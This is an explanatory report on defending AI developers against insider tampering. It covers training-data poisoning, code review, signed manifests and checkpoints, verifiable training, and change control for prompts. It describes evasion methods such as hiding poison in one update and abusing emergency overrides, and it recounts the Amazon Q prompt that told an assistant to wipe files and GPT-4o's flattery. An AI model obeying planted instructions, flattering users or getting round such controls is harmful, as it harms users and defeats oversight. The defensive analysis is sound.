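Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating something else. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. By then the bad versions had reached several test and frequently updated editions of Linux, but few of the stable ones that companies run on their servers.

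Freund's discovery is evidence that a capable person with access to the code and a reason to look can expose a very careful attack. It also took luck, because a faster backdoor would not have caused the delay that Freund investigated. Bias in a chatbot causes no such delay, because a model takes as long to recommend the wrong painkiller as the right one.

An AI developer has more staff than XZ Utils had and knows who they are, but it can still have a component that only one engineer understands, and colleagues may approve that engineer's changes on trust. It can also run software built from something other than the reviewed code. To guard against this, it can have an automatic system build every release from the approved source and let no one substitute their own copy.

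### Less attention for each change

AI tools now let developers write code much faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes submitted for review. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

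Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company also had more developers, so its monthly total of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
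|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, so each change received less of it. The number of pull requests without any human review rose much faster than the total. If the 89% applies to early 2025, that number was about nine times as high by April 2026.

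The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) also fell slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Reverts are an even poorer measure of sabotage, because engineers undo a change when they notice that it has caused a problem, and a successful saboteur keeps them from noticing. The figures would look the same if the company had become easier to sabotage.

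The company in this study had unlimited budgets for AI tools and pushed unusually hard for their use, so its experience may not be typical. Other research is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people working with AI had received no outside review or comment. The less of the existing code a contributor had written, the faster and less critically their AI-assisted pull requests were approved. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied attracted more comments on average than those written by people.

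He and colleagues also found that AI-written code drew about 9% more human comments than similar work by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing it. The decline seems to have affected everyone's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sampled at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for work with and without detectable use of AI. Its explanation is that reviewers may be paying less attention, though the added code may also have been more routine and needed fewer comments.

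Saboteurs can now also blame AI if a reviewer notices a flaw they planted. By the end of the period He and colleagues studied, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. If an engineer had asked an AI tool for a subtle flaw, only the record of the engineer's instructions would show that the flaw was deliberate.

### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads every line, does not tire and can recognize far more kinds of flaw than most developers. It might well have done better than the study participants who overlooked a password in an error log. One study of a company's AI reviewers measured how many pull requests they covered, not how many flaws they found, and notes that research has only begun to evaluate such tools.

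As with poisoned training data, false alarms would far outnumber real finds. Suppose 1,000 engineers each submit 44 pull requests a month, and one of the 44,000 contains deliberate sabotage. An AI reviewer that wrongly suspects 2% of honest changes would raise about 880 false alarms that month. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a person about 147 hours, roughly one full-time job. A company could afford that, but almost every alarm would be false, so the person checking them might start to dismiss them. Bots already wrote about half of all review comments at the company He and colleagues studied, so a serious warning could easily get lost.

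Testing an AI reviewer on accidental flaws would overstate how well it catches flaws planted by an insider, because staff can often run the company's reviewer on a draft before they submit it. A saboteur could keep rewriting the draft until the tool no longer flagged it, whereas repeatedly showing a suspicious change to a human colleague would attract attention. The company could limit this by keeping records of flagged drafts, or by running a second reviewer that staff cannot use in advance.

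The greatest risk comes from letting the tool approve changes. Late in the study period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which replaces the second person in a two-person approval rule with a program. This may be sensible for a change to the colour of a button, but in model training code it would remove the only other person who had to see the change. AI review is safer as an addition to human review.

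### Why training code is harder to review

In the Braz experiments, the code on the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw, which is often not true of training code. For example, an engineer could raise the minimum quality score for keeping a training example from 0.50 to 0.55 and explain that this removes more spam. A reviewer can see the new threshold in the code, but would have to examine the data to learn that most of the articles critical of a certain company score between 0.50 and 0.55.

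Engineers can usually write automatic tests that compare product code's output with a known right answer, such as the correct sales tax on a purchase. A new model has no known correct score, so training code that gives some examples slightly too much weight can pass every test, and a small drop in quality looks like ordinary variation between runs.

Reviewers can quite strictly test an author's claim that a change makes code faster without altering the results. They can run the old and new versions on the same small batch of data with the same random seed, and the results should match apart from tiny rounding differences. This would expose a hidden change to the calculation, provided the batch triggers it. The test does not help when the author openly intends to change the results, which is the purpose of most research code.

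Researchers also often run an experiment before anyone reviews its code, because most experiments fail and reviewing the code for all of them would waste effort. A developer can reasonably allow this for small tests. But before a run whose weights might reach users, somebody should review all the code it will use, including pieces that began as quick experiments and may have passed between researchers for months without anyone checking them.

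Some of the most important edits are very short. A one-line edit, for example, might replace a dataset with a newer version. A reviewer who approves it also approves every example in the new version, probably without opening the file.

### Deterrence and attribution

Review can stop crude changes if reviewers read carefully and nobody bypasses the process, as someone at xAI did in May 2025. Even a reviewer who misses most subtle flaws may discourage people from planting them, because anyone who submits a change for review has to show it to a colleague and leave a permanent copy under their own account. No experiment here measures this effect, since participants who were asked to find flaws had no reason to plant any. Cases of prosecuted saboteurs offer only weak evidence that review deters sabotage. Tinley at Siemens and Makwana at Fannie Mae both hid their code where colleagues were unlikely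 to read it. They may have been avoiding scrutiny, or their employers may not have required any.

Review records also help investigators after an incident. The Linux developers could list 435 changes from one university because each carried an author's name and email address. But the list missed a visiting student's address, which the university had to point out, and the patches that started the dispute had been submitted under invented names. Version control systems commonly let authors enter any name. A digital signature, which ties a change to a secret key that only the author should hold, is harder to forge, but a study of open-source projects found that 95.4% of contributors had never signed a change. A company can make its records more reliable by requiring staff to log in with verified accounts and rejecting changes under any other name.

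Once investigators suspect someone, they can examine everything that person wrote or approved, including changes that looked harmless at the time. The Linux developers knew where to look because Wu and Lu had described their method in a paper. One LWN reader pointed out that an attacker could have sent the same patches without publishing anything, and that most likely nobody would have noticed them.

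## Controls on who can add to training data

Anyone who can write to a training dataset after the developer's filters have run can bypass them, however accurate they are. Permission to add files to a folder of approved data is enough. The developer therefore has to be able to show that a model trained on exactly the data its staff approved.

Most of the controls that can show this come from ordinary software security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend nearly all of them but concede that many would slow research, which discourages companies from adopting them.

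### From source to signed checkpoint

Records should begin when the company acquires the data. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing the address and the time of collection, and for text written by a model, which model wrote it. An address alone is weak evidence of what was collected because the page can change. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes how outsiders exploit this by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still points to and putting their own material there. For one large image dataset, an effective attack could cost as little as $60.

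Storing a hash of each file along with its address exposes such changes, and hashing takes little compute. Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical 100-trillion-token corpus would occupy about 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about 111 hours, so 100 cores would need just over an hour if storage could supply the data fast enough.

The developer lists every file and its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the manifest has not changed and check the files against it. An engineer who can sign alone could replace both a file and its listed hash, so the key should belong to an automated service that signs only after two people approve the change.

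When a proposed manifest adds 300 examples to a dataset nobody had planned to change, reviewers can see the addition and ask why. The NSA asks only that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, which identifies the author but does not involve a second person.

Approved files should go into write-once storage, where staff can add and read files but not change or delete them. NSA advises storing an edited item as a new entry with a description of the change. It also accepts that companies may need to delete old material, and privacy law can require them to. A company can delete the content but keep its hash and the reason for the deletion, so investigators can tell an approved deletion from tampering.

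Data also passes through many programs before training, such as filters and tools that remove duplicates. Each program writes new files with new hashes, so the approved hashes of the raw files can't be used to check the final ones. A transformation log links the two by recording, for each step, the hashes of the input files, the program's version and settings, and the hashes of the output files. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a colleague can repeat the step on a separate machine and compare the hashes. They would differ if somebody had slipped in documents after the filter, because those documents would be in the stored files but not in the colleague's copy.

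Repeating only a sample of the filtering takes less work, but the chance of catching the insider depends on how many files contain poison. If 250 of 1,000 files of filtered data do, repeating the filtering for 10 files chosen at random would expose the poison about 94% of the time. If only one file does, the chance is 1%. The company would then have to repeat nearly all the filtering to be confident, which is probably feasible for post-training data.

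When training begins, the program that starts the run should hash every file again, compare the results with the signed manifest and stop if anything differs. In that case, NSA advises developers to abort the run and audit the whole database. The check has to happen as the files load, because an insider could otherwise swap a file between the check and its use. Anyone who can edit the training code could also remove the check or make the program read a file that is not in the manifest. A separate system that they cannot change should therefore run the check and block access to all other storage.

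Banerjee and Aarne also describe an insider who replaces a filter with a worse one, or spoils the data used to build it, so that poison from elsewhere gets through. Planting known malicious samples, as they recommend, would reveal this unless the insider can see the samples and write a filter that catches only those. The company should therefore change the samples often and hide them from the team that maintains the filter. Before training starts, it must remove any samples the filter missed. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filters among several teams so that few people understand the whole system, but acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and give those few people more power.

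Signed checkpoints protect against an insider who swaps the model's weights. Each signed record should contain hashes of the weights, the previous checkpoint and the data manifest, along with the version of the training code. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) points out that verifying a checkpoint does not reveal which datasets and training steps shaped the model, and suggests committing the dataset hashes to an append-only log before training starts. Banerjee and Aarne want the hash checks on the weights to continue periodically after release, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

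### Three files and a manifest

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on ratings of three answers to the painkiller question, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each rating is in its own file, which contains only that digit. Two people approve the ratings, and the company signs a manifest listing each file's SHA-256 hash. That night an engineer changes the first rating from 1 to 4.

| File | Answer it rates | Approved rating | Hash in the manifest | Rating at training | Hash at training |
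|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends the less safe painkiller | 1 | 6b86b273 | 4 | 4b227777 |
| B | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist | 3 | 4e074085 | 3 | 4e074085 |
| C | Recommends the safer painkiller | 5 | ef2d127d | 5 | ef2d127d |

The table gives the first eight characters of each hash. The program finds that file A does not match and refuses to start the run. The company knows which file changed, and its storage records should show which account changed it. If the engineer had also put the new hash in the manifest, its signature would have been invalid.

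Suppose the same engineer collects the ratings and writes 4 in file A before anyone approves it. Two colleagues look at the three files, see nothing odd and approve them. The manifest lists 4b227777 for file A, the company signs the manifest, and the files go into write-once storage. The training run starts because every hash matches and the signature is valid, and the company signs the resulting checkpoint as well. The model learns to recommend the less safe painkiller even though every control worked as designed.

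A careful colleague might notice one strange rating out of three, but some poisoned data looks harmless even to a reviewer who knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. After someone discovers the problem, investigators can still use data lineage to find who supplied the file, every later dataset that includes it and every model trained on it.

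### What the published guidance covers

NSA's guidance is the most detailed on data, but it is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed model developers in its 2024 profile for generative AI, which adapts its general framework for secure software development. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard that grades the evidence for how a company built a piece of software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, hosts SLSA and published a separate method for signing models in 2025.

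| Guidance | Training data | Weights | Main gap for insider tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hashes, signed revisions, an append-only record and a check before each run | Mostly assurances from outside suppliers | No second approver for a change |
| NIST profile | Protection from unauthorised changes, checks for poisoning, records of origin where known | Protection from unauthorised changes | Leaves the method to the developer |
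| SLSA | No specific treatment | Can treat a model file as the output of a build | Does not assess the data |
| OpenSSF model signing | Not its main purpose | A signed manifest of the model's files | Starts after training has finished |

SLSA's third build level helps protect against insiders because the build service must keep its signing keys away from the people whose builds it runs. A developer could apply the same idea to training runs. But Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that SLSA and Sigstore, a widely used signing system, largely overlook data lineage. They propose an automatic gate that admits a model or dataset only if it has signed statements about its data, code and training environment, and quarantines anything without enough evidence. Their short position paper describes planned tests of the gate but reports no results.

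The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this advice, so a company that followed it would probably pay for more data and gain little protection.

There is little public evidence that large developers follow any of this guidance for their training data. NVIDIA says it signs the models in its public catalogue using the OpenSSF method, and Google based SLSA on its internal software controls. The two-person approval that OpenAI described in 2024 applied to infrastructure code and access to weights. No leading developer appears to have reported keeping a signed manifest of everything it trains on. In January 2026 Forethought, an outside organisation, said it suspected that leading companies audited their finished models but did not track all their training data in a tamper-proof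 way. Companies may have such systems without disclosing them.

### Data that models and people produce

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written. A hash can show that nobody has changed the text since it was written, but the model that wrote it may itself carry a planted behaviour. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's text acquires one of that model's traits, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models come from the same base model, as they do when a company uses the model it is training to write more of its own training data. They know of no method for detecting such text. If a company records which model wrote each example, it can at least withdraw everything written by a model it later finds to be compromised.

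Forethought worries about examples that staff create partway through training. An insider with access to the half-trained weights could train a copy to be secretly loyal, calculate how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking examples that would push the original in the same direction. Forethought proposes this as an experiment and doesn't claim that anyone has done it. It suggests that developers use data created during training only after tracking and vetting its origin.

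In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, the answers don't exist in advance, so the company can only approve whatever produces and scores them. This includes the tasks, the simulated environments in which the model attempts them, and the code or weights and the instructions of the grader, which is the program or model that gives the scores. These are all files, so they can go in the manifest. If an insider added an instruction for the grader to prefer answers that name one drug manufacturer, the model could learn that preference without anyone writing a poisoned example.

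The company should also save the answers and scores as the run produces them, so that a colleague can rerun the approved grader on a sample. This takes a lot of storage and engineering. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, notes that saving enough to replay a run is especially difficult when the grader is a learned model.

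Human ratings are easy to store and hash, but a hash can't show that a rater was honest. A developer can reduce any one rater's influence by having several people judge the same pair of answers. With three raters and a majority vote, a dishonest rater decides the result only when the other two disagree. If the honest raters agree 80% of the time, the dishonest one still decides a fifth of the comparisons, which may be enough to bias the model's answers on a narrow subject. Records of who rated what can expose a person who keeps disagreeing with colleagues about one company's products. When an outside firm employs the raters, the developer also depends on that firm's records. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to provide an auditable history of who handled the data, but say methods for this need more research.

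### Training that nobody can repeat exactly

A company that suspected tampering could repeat the training run with the approved data and compare the final weights. Repeating the run is expensive, and two runs on different chips usually finish with different weights, and therefore different hashes, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the standard 64-bit number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips divide the work differently and add numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences grow over thousands of updates.

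*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds each intermediate result and logs which way it rounded the borderline values. An auditor with a different chip then repeats the run and rounds those values the same way. On three types of NVIDIA chip, this produced identical weights for two small models, an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The language model's log took up about 20 megabytes per update, while saving its weights each time would have taken 2.78 gigabytes.

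If the two sets of weights still differ, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the range each time to find where the runs first diverged. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about 10 comparisons. The search narrows the investigation to a short stretch of training, but the auditor must first repeat the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues left to future work the case of training across many machines, which large models require.

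A company investigating its own staff can repeat the training run on the same type of chip, which in these experiments gave identical results without the rounding log. Exact repetition is most realistic for a short post-training run, which is also where an insider's access matters most.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. In the problem they call "Proof-of-Training-Data", a developer has to convince a verifier, such as a regulator, that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over the training code, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals.

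The model's starting weights and the order of the data both depend on a hash of the dataset. Changing one example changes the whole order, so a dishonest developer can't easily invent a second dataset that would have led to the same weights. The verifier then tests each checkpoint on the data that supposedly preceded it. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage gradually fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the claimed data, the model probably did not train on it. The verifier can also rerun training between a few suspicious pairs of consecutive checkpoints and compare the results.

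With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters and checked some of the results on published models with up to a billion.

The memory test cannot detect extra data, because the verifier does not know which text to test for. Large additions were instead detected through an unusually big change in the weights between two checkpoints, and retraining confirmed them. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% of a different kind of text to a stretch of training that contained about 490 million tokens. The addition was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues reported. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions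 and inserted backdoors, and that it does not apply to reinforcement learning. It would help a regulator catch a company that lies about much of its data, but would do little to catch an employee who adds a few hundred examples.

The method also requires the verifier to see confidential data and weights and to have hardware that can repeat parts of the run. A company checking its own staff can meet both requirements, but if the suspect is the chief executive, the verifier needs to be an outsider. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests running the checks on a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage, so that the verifier learns the result without taking away the company's secrets.

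Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, but they are slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one 16-image update of an image model with 10 million parameters. Their own method took about six seconds per update on a comparable task. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for post-training, to complement data lineage records. The records show which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs show which batches it used.

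*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method that can detect added data. The system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, together with a hash of the data used, and links the records in a signed chain. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. Someone who trains on undeclared data must either break the chain or falsify a record that a replay might expose. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma report that it almost always detects undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning attacks use, and that Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect additions.

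Liu and Sharma designed the system to make published research more trustworthy. Their fast version relies on a disguised program and assumes that the person running the training cannot copy or alter it. That assumption is less safe when that person is an insider who also administers the computers.

They also spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If an insider adds one poisoned document to each of 250 updates, replaying a random 1% of the updates has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned update. The insider could instead try to put all 250 documents into one update. At about 1,680 tokens each, they total 420,000 tokens, which would fit into a single update of the size Choi and colleagues used. The chance of catching the poison would then fall to 1%. It is unclear whether poison packed so tightly would have a lasting effect, since Souly and colleagues scattered theirs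 through the data. If it did, the company would have to replay 95% of the updates for a 95% chance of catching it, almost as much work as training the model again.

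## Change control for live prompts and serving settings

An edited system prompt takes effect within minutes, so colleagues have far less time to catch tampering than they have with a poisoned dataset. Software companies have long used change control, the rules and tools that determine which edits go live, but it often doesn't cover prompts.

A prompt looks more like writing than software, and product staff may reword it several times a week to fix the chatbot's tone or describe a new feature. A full software release for each edit seems excessive, so some companies keep prompts in a settings store, a database from which running servers fetch their current instructions. Anyone who can write to that database can change the product without touching the code repository, so the repository's review rules don't apply.

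Companies also review other settings much less strictly than code, according to Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on secure engineering. They write that engineers who know not to release a program built from their own altered copy of the code "might not think twice" about releasing an unreviewed settings change.

A company can adopt a policy requiring review of every prompt edit, or it can set its servers to reject any prompt without proof of review. xAI had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and somebody bypassed it. An insider can ignore a policy, but getting past the server check requires defeating the software or persuading someone to approve the edit. Spradlin and colleagues add that servers should check what someone is releasing as well as who is releasing it, because an authorized person may be mistaken or malicious.

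### One edit from proposal to rollback

Suppose an engineer wants to add a line to the chatbot's prompt: "When a user asks about a medicine, mention any known interaction with alcohol." In a sound process, the edit goes through seven steps.

| Step | Tampering it stops | Tampering it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal in version control | Edits with no recorded author or earlier version | Any edit whose author doesn't mind leaving a record |
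| Approval by a second person | An openly biased line from one person | Disguised wording, or two people working together |
| Automated behaviour tests | Edits that spoil answers to the test questions | Edits that affect subjects nobody tests |
| Signed build | Text altered after approval, or taken from a private copy | Anything already in the official repository |
| Release to 1% of traffic | Obvious faults, before most users see them | Rare or plausible-looking bias |
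| Monitoring | Sudden changes in complaints or subject matter | Small or gradual changes |
| Rollback | Further harm from a fault that somebody has noticed | Harm that nobody has noticed |

Version control protects the prompt only if there is no other way to change it. The settings store should accept new text only from the release system. Administrators may still be able to reconfigure the release system or log on to a server directly, so Spradlin and colleagues advise companies to list every such route and block changes that skip review.

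The person who approves a change has to be a different person from the one who proposed it, not just someone using a different account. SLSA, the software build standard described earlier, gives the example of an attacker who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Someone who controls a bot with permission to approve changes can do the same. The usual remedies are to bar bots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviewers when a bot is involved.

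A colleague can read one line of prose carefully and still misjudge its effect. An instruction to prefer medicines with recently published safety data sounds prudent, but it would favour one manufacturer if only that manufacturer had published recently. Reviewers in the code experiments missed many plainly visible flaws, and prompts are even harder to review because it is hard to predict how a model will respond to a sentence.

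Automated tests give the model a fixed set of tasks with the old prompt and the new one, then compare the results. Crude edits should show up quickly, but detecting small effects takes many tasks. If the model passes 70% of tasks with the old prompt, the company would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. It could use fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. An insider who can read the tasks can also write an edit that doesn't change the results on them, so the company should hide some of the tasks from the people who write prompts.

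In a signed build, an automated system takes the approved text from the official repository, packages it with the other settings, and signs a record of each part's source and hash. Servers check the signature and the record before they load the package. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, this defeats attacks that use an unofficial copy or an experimental branch, add an unofficial option during the build, or alter the package afterwards. The servers check the record against a list of acceptable sources. Changes to that list also need two people, because an insider who could edit it without a second person could add their own source.

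The company then sends the new prompt to a small share of users. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, a 1% release covers 100,000. An edit that put an irrelevant subject into one answer in 100 would produce about 1,000 strange answers on the first day. An edit that affected only comparisons of two painkillers, which come up in perhaps one conversation in 100,000, would alter about one answer that day. After full release it would alter about 100 a day, and each might pass for a reasonable opinion.

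If monitoring reveals a fault, staff should be able to restore the last approved version at once, without new approval. This shortcut is safe only if the company marks withdrawn versions as invalid, because an insider could otherwise "restore" a prompt that the company had dropped for good reason. In July 2025, retired instructions returned to Grok by accident and caused similar damage.

### How Google refuses unreviewed software

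Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the best-documented example of such refusal, the company's own practice as of May 2024. Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization checks whether Borg may start a given program.

When someone asks Borg to run a program, Borg's central controller first uses the check to see whether the program meets the rules for that service. If it does, the controller issues a cryptographic credential that the program uses to identify itself to other Google systems. Otherwise Borg does not start the program, even if the person asking has permission to release software.

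By default, the rules require Google to be able to trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the official repository, which generally means that someone other than the author has reviewed it. Any settings supplied at release must also have been reviewed, so an engineer acting alone cannot change a program's start-up options. Each service's rules are also code, and changes to them require review.

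Google says it aims to limit "unilateral access", so that an employee acting alone cannot read or affect user data without authorisation and a justification. The check works the same way whether the employee is malicious, has had a password stolen or received access by mistake. Google (2019) credited the system with reducing insider risk, but its fuller description gives no count of incidents before or after the system was introduced, so the claim rests mainly on the reasoning behind the design.

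In an emergency, a developer at Google can override the block with a special flag and a written justification. The system logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Notifying the owning team helps less if the insider works on it, but the insider cannot easily keep the central team from finding out. A separate process checks running programs at least once a day, including those that used the emergency route. It tells the service's owners about any that break the current rules but leaves those programs running.

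The commercial version gives customers a similar override. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes an emergency flag that lets a non-compliant program start. The audit log records the flag's use so that staff can examine the release later, but this protects a customer only if somebody reads the log.

Google also lets services that handle no sensitive data follow looser rules or turn the check off, and it lets a few others opt out of blocking if they can justify it. Google says human review before release does not suit the rapid development of machine learning code. It uses other controls there but does not describe them. An AI developer that copied this exemption too broadly would release much of the code that shapes its models without human review.

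*Binary Authorization for Borg* does not mention system prompts, but its rules for code and settings would cover a prompt packaged with a program or supplied at release. A prompt that the program fetches from a database after starting would bypass the check unless the company controlled that database equally strictly.

### Approving a model and checking that it is the one in use

Releasing new weights should require at least the same controls as editing a prompt. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that someone independently confirm that the live model matches an approved checkpoint. They also recommend recording who approved the release, which tests the company ran and how it intended the model to behave. A record of intended behaviour lets investigators later tell a planted tendency from one the company wanted.

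An insider could swap the weights after release, so the company has to keep repeating the hash check. Hashing takes little compute, so the company can do it often, and it should because an insider can put the approved weights back before the next check. If the company checks once a day at a random time, it has only about an 8% chance of catching a swap that lasts two hours. Servers may hold weights in a compressed form or divide them between chips, and the company needs a reference hash for each arrangement.

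A matching hash on a stored file does not show that the file produced the answers. A compromised server could present the approved weights to the checker and run others. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype that checks, on its live systems, whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun to sign all its internal traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The signatures had already exposed one fault, which Anthropic called extremely rare and harmless. This is a company's short account of its own prototype, but it shows that such checks can run outside a laboratory.

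Even a perfect check on the weights would miss a changed prompt, including one that supplied the password for a backdoor. The reference must therefore also cover the prompt, filters and other serving settings.

### A planted prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 an outsider planted instructions in an official release of the code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant from Amazon Web Services. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the edit to 13 July from the project's public records. The release followed on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The planted text told the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources as part of a supposed cleaning task (AWSInsider, *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon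 Q*, 2025).

The attacker did not work at Amazon but gained an insider's access. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the attack to an access token, a digital key for automated systems, that had more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code. The attacker gave the news site 404 Media a simpler account, claiming to have submitted a proposed change and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter".

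A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Johnivan writes that the hacker wanted to warn users about weak security, so the error may have been deliberate. Either way, no control at Amazon stopped the release. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers all versions since its launch.

Signing the release would not have helped, because the malicious text was in the official repository and the official process packaged it. A release system that required a second person to approve every change since the previous version would probably have stopped it, provided the token could not also grant approvals or turn off the rule. AWS withdrew the bad version and issued a new one, but the planted text stayed on users' machines until they updated. Companies can recall a prompt more completely when they keep it on their own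 servers.

### Authorised changes that passed their tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through most of the steps in the table. It had a valid purpose and the company's approval. OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had expert staff try the model, and compared it with the old one on a small number of users. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering people.

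OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and flattery did well in the comparison with real users because people tend to like it. An insider could exploit the same gap in testing, since a chatbot that warmly and confidently recommends one company's painkiller might score better with users than one that compares the options carefully. OpenAI responded by allowing behaviour problems to block a launch even when the figures look good, and by planning an extra test phase with volunteers. Neither measure would stop an insider with a subtle aim, but an expert's concerns are now more likely to delay a release.

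A year later Anthropic had a similar experience with a smaller change, a cap on message length that it added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. After users complained, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. According to InfoQ (2026), the drop was missed partly because the original tests were too narrow to detect it and many staff were using a different version of the product from the public. InfoQ also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the tool had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the two largely agree on the symptoms.

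Gradual release made the problem harder to diagnose. Anthropic had made three separate changes, and each reached a different portion of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. A saboteur could hide a harmful edit among several legitimate ones in the same way.

Anthropic's response is the most specific public statement by a developer in 2026 about controlling prompt changes. The company promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and to use new tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. These measures are aimed at honest mistakes. Anthropic did not say that its servers would reject a prompt that had skipped them,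 so outsiders cannot tell whether the measures are technically enforced or depend on staff following them.

### Ways round a strict system

Emergency access is the most obvious route for tampering. An insider can invent an urgent fault, write a plausible justification and have a few minutes or hours before the security team responds. A false emergency will attract attention if staff use emergency access once a month, but not if they use it ten times a day. The company can reduce this risk by limiting emergency access to restoring an approved version or switching off a feature. Writing new text in an emergency would still require a second person, who could be on call.

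Some approvers do not read what they approve. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* puts blind approval outside the standard's scope, along with collusion and changes designed to trick the reviewer. The standard treats the agreement of two trusted people as a stand-in for what the company wants. Software can prove that a second person clicked "approve" but not that they understood the edit.

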